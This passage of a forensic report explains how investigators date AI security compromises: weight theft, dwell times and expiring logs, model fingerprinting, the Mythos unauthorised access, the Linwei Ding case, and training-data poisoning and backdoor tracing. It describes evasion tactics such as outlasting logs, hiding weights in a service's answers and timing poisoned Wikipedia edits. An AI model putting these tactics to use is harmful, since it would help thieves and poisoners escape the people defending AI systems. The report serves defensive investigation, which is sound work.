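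SolarWinds initially gave September 2019 as the start of its compromise. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* quotes its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, calling this the earliest suspicious activity that investigators had identified. CyberScoop's *SolarWinds CEO reveals much earlier hack timeline, regrets company blaming intern* (2021) reports that he moved the date to January 2019 in May 2021. According to Cybersecurity Dive, investigators had come across revealing code by chance while the company was working through hundreds of terabytes of data. The new date extended the known duration before discovery in December 2020 from about 15 months to nearly two years. Ramakrishna described the January activity as early reconnaissance but also said that the attackers may have been inside the company's environment, so it isn't entirely clear whether January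 marks the first probing or the first access.

#### Passwords, keys and backups

The theft of a password or key must fall between its creation and its first misuse. Microsoft created the signing key in 2016 and the first known misuse was in May 2023, an interval of about seven years. The company had meant to retire the key in March 2021. If it had replaced such keys every year, the interval for each would have been about a year at most, so regular replacement helps with dating as well as security. After Microsoft cancelled the key, its own systems no longer used it, so every later attempt to sign something with it had to come from the intruders, and investigators could use those attempts to find more of their activity.

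Microsoft tried to narrow the seven-year window. In September 2023 it wrote that the group had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure, during an earlier intrusion in 2021. It later told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and it corrected the public account in March 2024. By then it had considered 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the theft happened. A technically plausible route, such as the crash dump, cannot date a theft unless some record shows that the intruder used it.

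Backups can preserve what an intruder later removed. In several BRICKSTORM cases, investigators found the malware in old backup images after it was gone from the live systems. But intruders sometimes destroy backups. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the annual summary from Google's incident-response firm, describes ransomware groups that find and delete backups so that victims have to pay. An intruder who wants to stay hidden has less reason to do this, because missing backups attract attention.

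### Wrong clocks, forged times and deleted logs

A wrong clock can make two events appear in the wrong order. Suppose an intruder logs in at 14:00 and edits a training file at 14:03, but the file server's clock is seven minutes slow and records the edit at 13:56. The edit appears to come before the login, and an investigator might blame somebody else. To correct the times, the investigator can find an event that both machines recorded, such as a connection between them, and adjust the other entries by the difference between the two timestamps. If the difference grows over time, the investigator needs comparisons from several dates.

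*Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in four other countries, recommends that network devices record the time of significant events in UTC to the millisecond, synchronise their clocks with several reliable sources, and raise a conspicuous alarm when synchronisation fails. A clock error of a few minutes seldom matters when the dating interval is months long, but it can matter a great deal when two intruders were active on the same day or a sale closed at a particular hour.

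Forged file times are harder to correct. An intruder who controls a machine can give a new file the same date as the files around it, which is known as timestomping. This usually makes the file look older than it is. In the invented case, if someone swapped the model file in September and set its date to May, the compromise would appear to have happened before the sale. The best check is a record that the intruder couldn't reach. If a file dated May is missing from a complete July backup of the same folder, either the date is false or someone put the file there after the backup.

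Deleting logs also destroys evidence, but it may leave a gap that an investigator can date. Mandiant reports that some intruders clear logs and disguise changes to files, which makes it nearly impossible to work out when they stole data. It recommends sending log entries to a central store immediately and setting an alarm for when they unexpectedly stop. Under the NCSC guidance, devices should record any attempt to clear or manipulate their logs. A central store is only useful if the intruder can't get into it with the same stolen password. Some companies also have an independent party seal their logs in advance.

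Intruders can wait for logs to expire instead of deleting them. Insurance Journal (2025) carried a Bloomberg report on F5, a company whose equipment directs and protects network traffic for many governments and large firms. According to people F5 had briefed, intruders using BRICKSTORM got in during late 2023 and then did almost nothing for more than a year. One of these people called this a typical way to outlast logs, since companies often keep them for only about a year. F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August 2025. It declined to comment on the account, so the 2023 date and the motive both depend on unnamed sources. Whatever the motive, if the date is right, any logs of the entry kept for only a year would have expired before F5 discovered it.

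#### Devices that keep almost no records

Intruders often target devices that retain little evidence. Firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways have little storage and can't run the security software that monitors ordinary computers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that examining the files or memory of such devices is difficult and often yields few traces. Some malware runs only in memory, so an administrator who restarts a suspicious firewall as a precaution may erase the only evidence of when the intruder arrived.

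The February 2025 guidance from the NCSC and its partners asks manufacturers for enough storage that devices do not overwrite old log entries too soon. Progress seems slow. In July 2026 one of the agency's technical directors wrote that investigators still often have to rely on reverse engineering, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Embed ‘Forensic Observability’ in Network Devices*.

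In at least two BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders used a server that manages virtual machines to copy an entire virtual machine. They took files from the copy without switching it on, so its security software never ran. In the example that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruders began copying at 03:37 and deleted the copy at 04:05, and the only record was in the management server's log. The same method would work on a virtual machine whose disk contained model weights, and examining the original machine would reveal nothing.

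### How long intruders stay

Across more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, Mandiant found a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The overall median had fallen from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek.

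The overall median is a poor guide to a hidden compromise of a model because many intruders want to be noticed. In ransomware cases, 44% of victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, who were asking for money. A thief who wants to keep using stolen weights, or someone who plants a backdoor for later use, benefits from staying undetected, so the espionage figure of 122 days seems the better comparison. At least half of the espionage intrusions went undiscovered for that long, by which time a 90-day log would no longer cover their start.

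The BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted much longer, at 393 days on average. Yoder and colleagues report that in many cases this was longer than victims kept logs, and the traces of the original break-in were gone. Logs kept for 90 days would miss about the first 303 days of an average intrusion. Kutscher concludes that companies should keep logs well beyond 90 days, and Mandiant recommends at least a year for administrative logs from network devices. A log of exactly one year would still miss the first 28 days of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, including the initial access.

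The average stay can't have been calculated from 90-day logs alone, since those logs can't show a stay of more than 90 days. Some of the start dates must have come from evidence that lasts longer, such as a malware file in an old backup.

#### Why dwell times tend to be too short

Because dwell time is counted from the first known trace, expired logs can make it appear much shorter than it was. If investigators have only logs that go back *R* days, and the intruder was present for *T* days, the longest dwell time they can report is the smaller of *T* and *R*. For example, if three intrusions lasted 60, 200 and 800 days, investigators with 90-day logs would report 60, 90 and 90 days. The average would fall from 353 days to 80, and the 800-day intrusion would appear to be the same length as the 200-day one.

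Expired logs distort a median less than an average. If an intrusion that lasted 800 days is recorded as 90, it still falls above the 14-day median, so expired logs alone would probably not change that figure much. They could change the 122-day figure for espionage considerably. Both figures are also affected because investigators may overlook an early trace that still exists, as happened at SolarWinds, and because undiscovered intrusions aren't counted.

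An intrusion may also look older than it was because of a forged file time or an old trace left by an unrelated intruder. These mistakes require a particular deception or confusion, whereas log expiry affects every investigation that depends on old logs.

### Working out an interval from logs and a backup

Suppose a company discovers an intruder on its training server on 1 October. Its logs cover 90 days, so they go back to 3 July, and the intruder is already active on the first day. A backup of the server from 10 February looks clean. If it is, the intrusion began between 10 February and 3 July, which are 143 days apart in a non-leap year. The logs show a dwell time of 90 days, but the intruder may have been inside for as many as 233.

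This holds only if the intruder would have left traces in the February backup. An intruder who was only logging in with a stolen password at that point might not have changed any files on the server, and malware that ran only in memory would not be in an ordinary disk backup. The intruder might also have been on the firewall, which the company didn't back up. In that case, the February copy could still help date the compromise of the training server, but not the intruder's entry into the company's network.

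The search method also matters. Yoder and colleagues never saw the BRICKSTORM intruders use the same malware file at two victims, so a search of the backup for exact copies of known malware files would probably find nothing. They had more success with rules that look for characteristic patterns in the code. If investigators recover the intruder's files from the server in October, they should search the February backup again for those files and for related changes, such as an altered startup script. A clean result would then make it less likely that the intruder was already there in February, but wouldn't rule it out.

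More backups can shorten the interval. If the company also kept copies from the tenth of each month, and the April copy is clean while the May copy contains the malware, the interval shrinks to the 30 days between them. With so few copies, testing them all is safer than trying to save time by testing the middle copy first and then only the earlier or later half. That shortcut assumes that the malware stayed in place once installed, and the BRICKSTORM intruders sometimes removed theirs. If the March copy also contains the malware, the intrusion began by 10 March, even though the April copy is clean.

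The logs continue to expire until someone saves them. If nobody does so until 1 November, they go back only to 3 August, and the late limit moves a month later. Suppose the company was sold on 15 July. The whole interval falls before the sale if the logs were saved on 1 October, but if they were saved a month later, it runs from 10 February to 3 August, and the records no longer show which owner had the server when the intruder got in.

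## Dating the theft of model weights

The monthly backups in the last example could help because the intruder had put malware on the server. Backups can't date a theft of weights in the same way, because copying leaves the file unchanged. Investigators have to use access records, outgoing traffic and any copy that turns up somewhere else.

Access records are hard to use, even if the company switched them on and kept them long enough. Servers load the weights whenever they start, and engineers move checkpoints between machines, so a month's log may contain hundreds of legitimate reads. A read by a thief using an engineer's password can look the same. Investigators can look first for reads by a machine that never runs the model, or by an account whose owner was on holiday. Some systems also store the time a file was last read, but the next legitimate read overwrites it.

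### How long the copying takes

The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. A model of one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours. A thief who keeps to 10 megabits per second to avoid attention needs 18.5 days.

| Copy | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
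|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 16 times smaller | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100 times smaller | 20 gigabytes | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours |

The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* by Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026). A thief can compress a model further than a company serving customers can, because the thief doesn't need the compressed model to run efficiently and can repair much of the damage later with further training. The middle row of the table is closer to what they tested than the bottom row. They reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and after repair it scored 54.9% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 56.5% originally. A 7-billion-parameter model, which got much less repair training, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits. For compression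 of 100 times or more, they mainly relied on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, without fully testing its performance.

A report on a slow theft should give the dates when copying started and finished. Suppose a thief starts sending the uncompressed file at midnight on 6 June, at 10 megabits per second, and finishes at midday on 24 June. If the company changes owners on 15 June, nearly half of the file leaves under the old owner and the rest under the new one. The thief doesn't have a complete model until 24 June, and Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less.

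The fast transfer appears in traffic records as a surge lasting several hours. The slow one adds 108 gigabytes a day, which might go unnoticed in a busy service's traffic, so an investigator should add up the data sent to each outside address over several weeks. Looking only for totals near 2 terabytes would miss a compressed copy.

Traffic records that begin partway through a transfer can still help estimate when it started. Suppose the weights file is 2 terabytes, and the records begin on 10 June and show 1.2 terabytes going to an unfamiliar address at a steady 10 megabits per second. If the thief was sending the whole file uncompressed, the missing 0.8 terabytes took about 7.4 days, which puts the start around 2 June. This is only an estimate, because the thief may have paused, compressed the file or used a second address, but the transfer had certainly begun by 10 June.

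Some thefts would leave no unfamiliar address in the traffic records. In the scenario that Brown and colleagues study, the thief hides the weights in the answers that a public service sends to its users. An employee who carries the file out on a portable drive creates no outgoing traffic. If a thief copies the file to another machine inside the company and sends it out months later, the traffic records show when the file left but not when it was first copied.

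Compression makes it less likely that anyone notices the theft while it is happening. Brown and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day. The chance of going unnoticed for *T* days is then 0.999 to the power *T*, which is about 98% for the 18.5-day transfer and 99.9% for the 28-hour one. The daily rate is a guess, and they acknowledge that more activity might raise it. If it's roughly right, most thefts of this kind would be discovered only afterward, when investigators have to rely on whatever records are left.

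### What a surfaced copy proves

Suppose a weights file appears on a download site on 1 September, and its hash matches that of a checkpoint the laboratory saved on 12 March. Somebody must have taken that copy between 12 March and 1 September, because those exact weights did not exist earlier. The match does not show when the intruder first got in. They could have had access since January and waited for a better version of the model, or taken other checkpoints earlier.

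Laboratories often keep old checkpoints, so the date of the next checkpoint does not narrow the interval. Even if the laboratory saved a newer version on 19 March, a thief could have copied the older one from an archive in August. The latest possible date for the theft moves earlier only if the laboratory got rid of the old version. If reliable records show that it deleted its last copy on 30 April, and no copy remained in a backup or with a business partner, the interval shrinks to 12 March–30 April.

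The date of the checkpoint itself also needs checking, and the training log is better evidence for it than the file's creation time.

Converting the weights to another format or compressing them changes the hash, but the investigator can still compare the weights' values with those of each saved checkpoint to find the closest. This should work well if the thief has changed little. After a lot of further training, the copy will differ from all of the laboratory's checkpoints, and neighbouring checkpoints may be too similar to show which one was stolen. Checkpoints can also help date tampering, if the investigator finds the first one that contains the change.

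#### Marking copies before anyone steals them

Brown and colleagues propose hiding a forensic watermark in the weights to make later copies easier to date. The watermark is a 128-bit message recording the exact time and the server or data centre. An error-correcting code lets investigators recover the message even if later training damages some of it. Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the entire message.

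The time in the message is when the company applied the mark, so it gives only the earliest time the theft could have happened. It could also give the latest time if the company replaced the mark every day and kept no old marked copies. A stolen file with Tuesday's mark would then have been copied from storage between Tuesday's marking and Wednesday's. If every layer had its own mark, a thief who spent weeks copying the live file might get layers with different dates.

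This is promising, but 1.2 million tokens is very little further training, and Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it. They also tested only one layer and assumed that others would behave similarly. Staeves and colleagues mention a simpler method, in which developers get a model to memorise an artificial, abnormal piece of data. This can help identify the model's owner, but it helps date the theft only if someone recorded when the model learned the data.

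### Recognising an altered copy

Before investigators can use a surfaced model to date a theft, they have to establish that it comes from the stolen one. Fingerprinting looks for a characteristic that survives changes to a model and that unrelated models don't share. A derivation test uses such characteristics to determine whether one model descends from another. The better tests also give the probability that unrelated models would produce the same result by chance.

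#### Comparing the weights

Training normally starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the trained model. Each layer of a network contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match every unit in one model to the most similar unit in another. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to match the unit in the same position, whereas models that started from separate random numbers produce matches in random order. From this they calculate a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance.

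"Independence Tests for Language Models" reports a test that correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what its original developer had used. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B, but it does not show when the model was leaked.

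A thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the model's units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that tolerates shuffling and changes in the model's structure. It still identified related models after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee about false alarms. On 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread roughly as chance would predict. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from separate random starts, and one of the four comparisons gave 0.027, which would have been a false accusation at the common 5% threshold. Since related pairs gave values near zero, a much stricter threshold seems sensible.

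Two models can also be related because both descend from a third. If the laboratory built its model on Llama, any other Llama-based model may pass the test even if nobody stole anything. The investigator has to show that the suspect model shares something the laboratory added, for example by showing that it is closer to the laboratory's March checkpoint than to the original Llama.

Other weight comparisons give less certainty. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei's model appears to derive from Alibaba's. Huawei denied this. The paper also treats the match as evidence that such patterns survive training on 15 trillion tokens, which is circular, because the patterns survived only if Huawei's model does derive from Alibaba's. Even if it does, there would be no break-in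 for investigators to date, because Alibaba publishes the Qwen weights.

*FNF* (2026) objects that existing methods mostly compare models of the same structure and size, and overlook copies that someone has enlarged and then trained further. This criticism is fair for the simpler tests but applies less to Zhu and colleagues' second test, which traced the layers of a smaller Llama model to the larger model Meta cut down to make it.

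*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family using patterns connected with how models refuse requests. Its method matched all 76 altered models to the right one of six families, with the narrowest margins for models made by merging others. The right family was always among the options, so the test didn't measure how often the method would wrongly match an unrelated model. Eight independently trained models looked almost completely different from one another, which is some evidence that such false matches are uncommon.

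#### Comparing the answers

If the suspect runs the model on a private server, investigators can't examine the weights, but they can still send the model questions. One of the strongest tests uses the order in which the original developer trained on its data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that models remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. The test measures how well the suspect model predicts each example and checks whether it predicts later examples better. Developers usually shuffle their data, so a model unconnected to that training run should show no such pattern.

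The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models. For three of the weakest results, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model. The test needs more queries after further training. After another 544 billion tokens of training, Kuditipudi and colleagues got a p-value below one in 10 billion using 64 million tokens of queries. After 2.3 trillion more, they needed 256 million tokens of queries to get below one in 10,000.

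The test requires the developer to have kept the training order, which is another reason to preserve training records. The test might also help date a theft, although Kuditipudi and colleagues did not try this. If a thief took a checkpoint saved on 12 March, the copy should show signs of training on examples used before that day but not on those used afterwards. A clear point in the training order where those signs stop would indicate which checkpoint the thief took, even if the developer had deleted it.

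Less demanding methods need no such records. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), Hu, Jiang and colleagues searched for prompts that make a model and its descendants prefer the same words. They report high detection rates and almost no false positives on five base models and about 700 altered versions. In *TokenPrint* (2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen gave 32 models 250 prompts and compared the words each model considered most likely to come next. Their method scored a pair of close relatives higher than a pair of models from different groups about 86% of the time.

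The method was less good at identifying the exact parent. In tests on five models with known parents, it ranked the right one first once and second four times. When Wu and colleagues removed the parent from the list of candidates, the method ranked another model from the same developer first in all five cases. Similar training data can also look like copying. Three pairs of models trained on identical data, but with no weights in common, had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for three models and their actual parents. A match from this method is a good reason to demand the weights for a proper comparison, but it would be weak evidence of theft in court.

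### Imitation and unauthorised use

People also speak of stealing a model when nobody has taken the weights. In July 2026, two senior US officials called it "stealing" when Chinese companies trained their models on the answers of American ones, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. This form of imitation is called distillation. In other cases, an outsider uses a model without permission while it stays on its owner's servers. The evidence and the relevant dates differ in each case.

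| What happened | What the outsider gets | Main evidence | Earliest possible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The model itself | Access and traffic records, or a surfaced copy | When the developer saved the stolen version |
| Imitation | Answers for training another model | Query logs and the imitator's training data | When the original model first answered outsiders |
| Unauthorised use | Answers | Login and query logs, including a contractor's | When the hosted model became reachable |

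Matching answers can't distinguish theft from imitation. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that characteristic traces in a model's writing remain detectable in models distilled from it. Even the training-order test doesn't strictly rule out imitation, because a model trained on another's answers is not independent of it. Comparing weights is more useful for telling the two apart. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as unrelated if it started from its own random weights, so a match in the weights points to copying or a common ancestor. If only the answers match, imitation or similar training data is a better explanation.

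#### Access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, news organisations reported unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had given to only a few companies because of its hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor. On 22 April, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and told CBS News, in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, that it had detected no compromise of its own systems.

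None of these reports says that anyone took the weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers, to guess where the model was hosted. The group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention. Under the test of dependence used earlier, the compromise began when the group first reached the model, not with the Mercor breach, because the information came from another company's systems.

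The reported start date is unusually precise, but it comes from an unnamed person and documents that Bloomberg saw. The contractor's login records would be the obvious way to check it. The end of the access should be easier to date than the end of a weight theft, because the company can close the accounts and look for further queries. A thief with the weights can use them indefinitely without contacting the company.

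### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, concerned one of the few thefts from an AI company for which the dates of copying are public. Ding took trade secrets about the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The case shows how investigators can date copying by an insider, although it did not concern model weights.

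The original indictment, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, alleged that Ding uploaded material to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published after the trial, dated the uploads from about May 2022 to April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer. Dating the theft from that download would put its start about 19 months too late.

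Google had employed Ding since 2019 and given him access to confidential information, so the compromise began with his first unauthorised upload rather than a break-in. The theft was discovered no later than March 2024, when prosecutors first indicted Ding, so that upload went undetected for at most about 22 months. Prosecutors also said an intern had used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China. Door records could therefore have misled an investigator trying to establish who was at a computer on a given day.

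The Ding case is only a partial guide to weight theft. Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages, which would generate a tiny amount of traffic compared with a 2-terabyte model. He also uploaded them to a service run by his employer, where records of the uploads may have been easier to get than from a foreign hosting company.

A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, a federal judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven trade-secret convictions remained, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret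 theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

The dates of the copying mattered to the espionage counts. The judge, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that the Chinese government would benefit. Some of the most suggestive evidence came from late 2023, months after the last upload, when Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai and promised in the application to help China build up its computing power.

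## Dating changes to training data and training pipelines

Tampering with training data can be easier to date than a theft, because the altered examples may still be in the company's storage. Some of each example's history is also in records that neither the company nor the intruder controls. Investigators have to find the examples that caused the bad behaviour and then work out where each one came from.

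### The four dates of a poisoned document

A poisoned web document has four dates, in this order: when it was written, published, collected by the laboratory, and used in training. The laboratory's compromise starts with collection. If the download records are missing, the other dates still limit when that happened, because the laboratory must have collected the document after it was published and before the model trained on it.

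| Date | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Edit histories, drafts, mentions of datable events | Authors can reuse old text or forge a date |
| Published | Web archives, a site's edit history, domain registrations | Archives visit many pages only rarely |
| Collected | Crawl records, the raw download, versions of the dataset | The records may contain the address but not the content |
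| Trained on | Training order, training logs | Several training runs may have used the same document |

Suppose the backdoor in the invented case came from a web programming tutorial that the laboratory had downloaded two years earlier, on 2 June. The poisoned text mentions a software version that came out on 10 April, so the author must have finished the text after that date. A web archive saved a clean copy of the page on 3 May and a poisoned copy on 20 June. The domain registration shows that the site changed owners on 14 May.

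If the laboratory kept its raw download and the poison is in it, someone published the poison between 3 May and 2 June, and the compromise began on 2 June. The new owner is an obvious suspect and would have published it after 14 May, but the old owner or a hacker could have changed the page before the site changed hands.

If the laboratory kept only the page's address, the evidence is much weaker. Someone poisoned the page between 3 May and 20 June, and the laboratory visited it in the middle of that period, so it may have collected the clean version. If the prepared training data survives, it could show which version the laboratory collected, because tokens can be turned back into text.

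Removing duplicates can also mislead investigators. If the laboratory collected the same poisoned text from three sites and kept one copy, the copy left in the prepared data may be from the last download. The compromise would then seem to have started later than it did.

If the developers saved the order of the training data, or can reproduce it from the settings, they can use it with the training log to find when the model was first trained on the tutorial. If that was on 9 September, the poison entered the weights more than three months after the laboratory collected the tutorial.

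### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

An attacker can buy web domains that a dataset lists after their owners let the registrations expire. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer sees one image at an address and a user who downloads it later gets another. COYO-700M, a collection of some 700 million images, took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000.

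The maintainer and each user of such a dataset download its contents on different dates, and a single user's download can take a long time. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests they received for a year. Some users fetched an entire dataset in a few hours, while others took several weeks or stopped and resumed from a different network address. Investigators therefore need the download time of the particular file, since the date on the finished dataset could be weeks too late. The website's server may have logged the laboratory's visit, as the servers in the experiment did, but an attacker who owns the site has no reason to share the log.

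Carlini and colleagues also searched for attacks that had already happened. Changed content alone was a poor sign of an attack, because about 175 million of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed at least slightly between its release in November 2021 and April 2022. They therefore looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. In a smaller dataset for which they had the original images, one domain fitted this pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. Two more appeared to have new owners, but the old owners had only let their registrations lapse. They found no domain in LAION-400M that fitted the pattern.

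The same comparison can date an attack. If a malicious image is in an August download of the dataset but not in an April one, someone replaced the original image between those downloads. If the domain hosting the image was sold in June, June is a likely start date. However, the check used only the most recent purchase date, so if the attacker later sold the domain, it would give the wrong owner and month.

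Wikipedia records the exact time of every edit, but a malicious edit may be online for only a few minutes. Wikipedia takes snapshots of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and many developers train on Wikipedia snapshots. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when the snapshot software would copy a given article and edit it just beforehand. The edit would stay in the snapshot even if moderators removed it from the live article minutes later.

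A snapshot takes nearly a day to complete, so it may include an evening edit to one article and miss a morning edit to another. Comparing the snapshot's copy of an article with the article's edit history shows which revision was captured and when that revision was published. An investigator who looked only at the live article would see nothing wrong.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a hash of every item, so that users could check that their copy matched what the maintainer saw. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, but several released later in 2023 did not. Signed datasets, a kind of record sealed in advance, go further. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size, and the poisoning of DeepSeek R1's training data came two years later.

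### Tracing bad behaviour back to training examples

So far the investigator has known which document to examine. If the trigger is a known string, a text search of the training data may be enough to find the other poisoned examples. If nobody knows the trigger, or the poisoned examples don't contain it in a recognisable form, investigators need a way to trace the model's bad behaviour to the examples that caused it.

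#### Discarding the innocent examples

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from a single wrong answer, such as a stop sign that a model has labelled as a speed limit. They also need the model and all of its training data. The method then works by elimination:

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's weights would change if it forgot that example.
2. Divide the examples into two groups, so that those with similar effects on the weights are together.
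3. Retrain the model briefly to make it forget one group while remembering the rest.
4. Give the model the attack input again. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the attack did not need that group, and the investigator can discard it.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and continue until no further group can go.

Shan and colleagues tested this method on nine combinations of attack and dataset. Between 98.4% and 99.8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found between 96.8% and 99.9% of all the poisoned examples. It took about three and a half hours on the largest dataset, which had 2.6 million images of faces.

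The few poisoned examples that the method misses could matter a good deal for dating. In one test, which used a pair of glasses as the trigger, the method missed about 3% of the poisoned photographs. The attack's success rate fell by only 0.08% without them, so someone repairing the model can ignore such examples. But an intruder's first attempts may well be clumsy and contribute little, and if the method misses them, the tampering will seem to have started later than it did. After a successful trace, it therefore makes sense to search for other material from the same source, whether or not it affected the model.

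The method also assumes that the attacker poisoned at most half of the data and did not otherwise interfere with training, so it would not suit a case where someone swapped a model file on a server.

Methods based on forgetting can also fail when two contributors supply copies of the same poison, as Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) point out in *UTrace*. When the investigator makes the model forget one contributor's data, the other's copies keep the attack working, so each contributor in turn looks innocent. Rose and colleagues also built attacks to confuse these methods. In one, two of ten contributors supplied poison with deliberately inconsistent labels. On a scale where 1 means every guilty contributor ranks above every innocent one, the forgetting method scored 0.48 and their own method scored more than 0.99.

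#### Measuring each example's influence

Rose and colleagues adopted an alternative from Gradient Aggregated Similarity (GAS), a method that Hammoudeh and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses gradients, which describe how training on an example would change each of the model's weights. If a training example pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the attacker's desired answer would, it probably helped teach the model that answer.

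The investigator makes this comparison at several checkpoints saved during training. With *g*ₜ(*z*) for the gradient of training example *z* at checkpoint *t*, *g*ₜ(*a*) for the gradient of the attack, and *η*ₜ for the learning rate, which is the size of the training steps at that point, the score is:

score(*z*) = Σₜ *η*ₜ × cos(*g*ₜ(*z*), *g*ₜ(*a*))

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose there are two checkpoints, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.05. A poisoned example with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. A clean example with cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 scores 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005. An extra copy of the poisoned example elsewhere in the data doesn't lower its score, so splitting the poison between contributors gives an attacker less protection.

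UTrace applies this to organisations that train a model together without showing one another their data, such as hospitals with patient records. For each contributor, it averages the scores of only the highest-scoring examples, 32 in most of the tests, because an average over all the contributor's data would hide a small amount of poison. The training software also stores compressed gradients, so investigators don't later need the original data, which the contributors may have deleted by then.

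Rose and colleagues set the threshold for an accusation high enough that it would rarely accuse an innocent contributor. With ten contributors and a standard image dataset, UTrace then identified the following shares of the guilty ones:

| Attack | One guilty contributor | Four guilty contributors |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets: visible trigger, wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation: wrong labels for one kind of image | 72.2% | 24.0% |
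| Sleeper Agent: hidden trigger, correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Witches' Brew: one target image, correct labels | 50.0% | 0% |

UTrace did badly when the attacker left the labels correct and changed the images only slightly. But in the Witches' Brew tests, its top-ranked contributor was always guilty, even when nobody's score was high enough for an accusation. Investigators could reasonably use such a ranking to decide whose records to examine first, but not to blame anyone.

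UTrace also depends on checkpoints that the developer chose before anyone knew about the attack. Rose and colleagues spaced the checkpoints evenly, which they acknowledge may work poorly if the model learns the bad behaviour very early or very late.

In federated learning, a related arrangement, each participant trains on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed FLForensics to identify the participants behind an attack. They found that defences during training often work poorly when many participants are malicious or when the participants' data differ greatly, so investigating afterwards may be the only way to identify those responsible.

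#### From examples to dates

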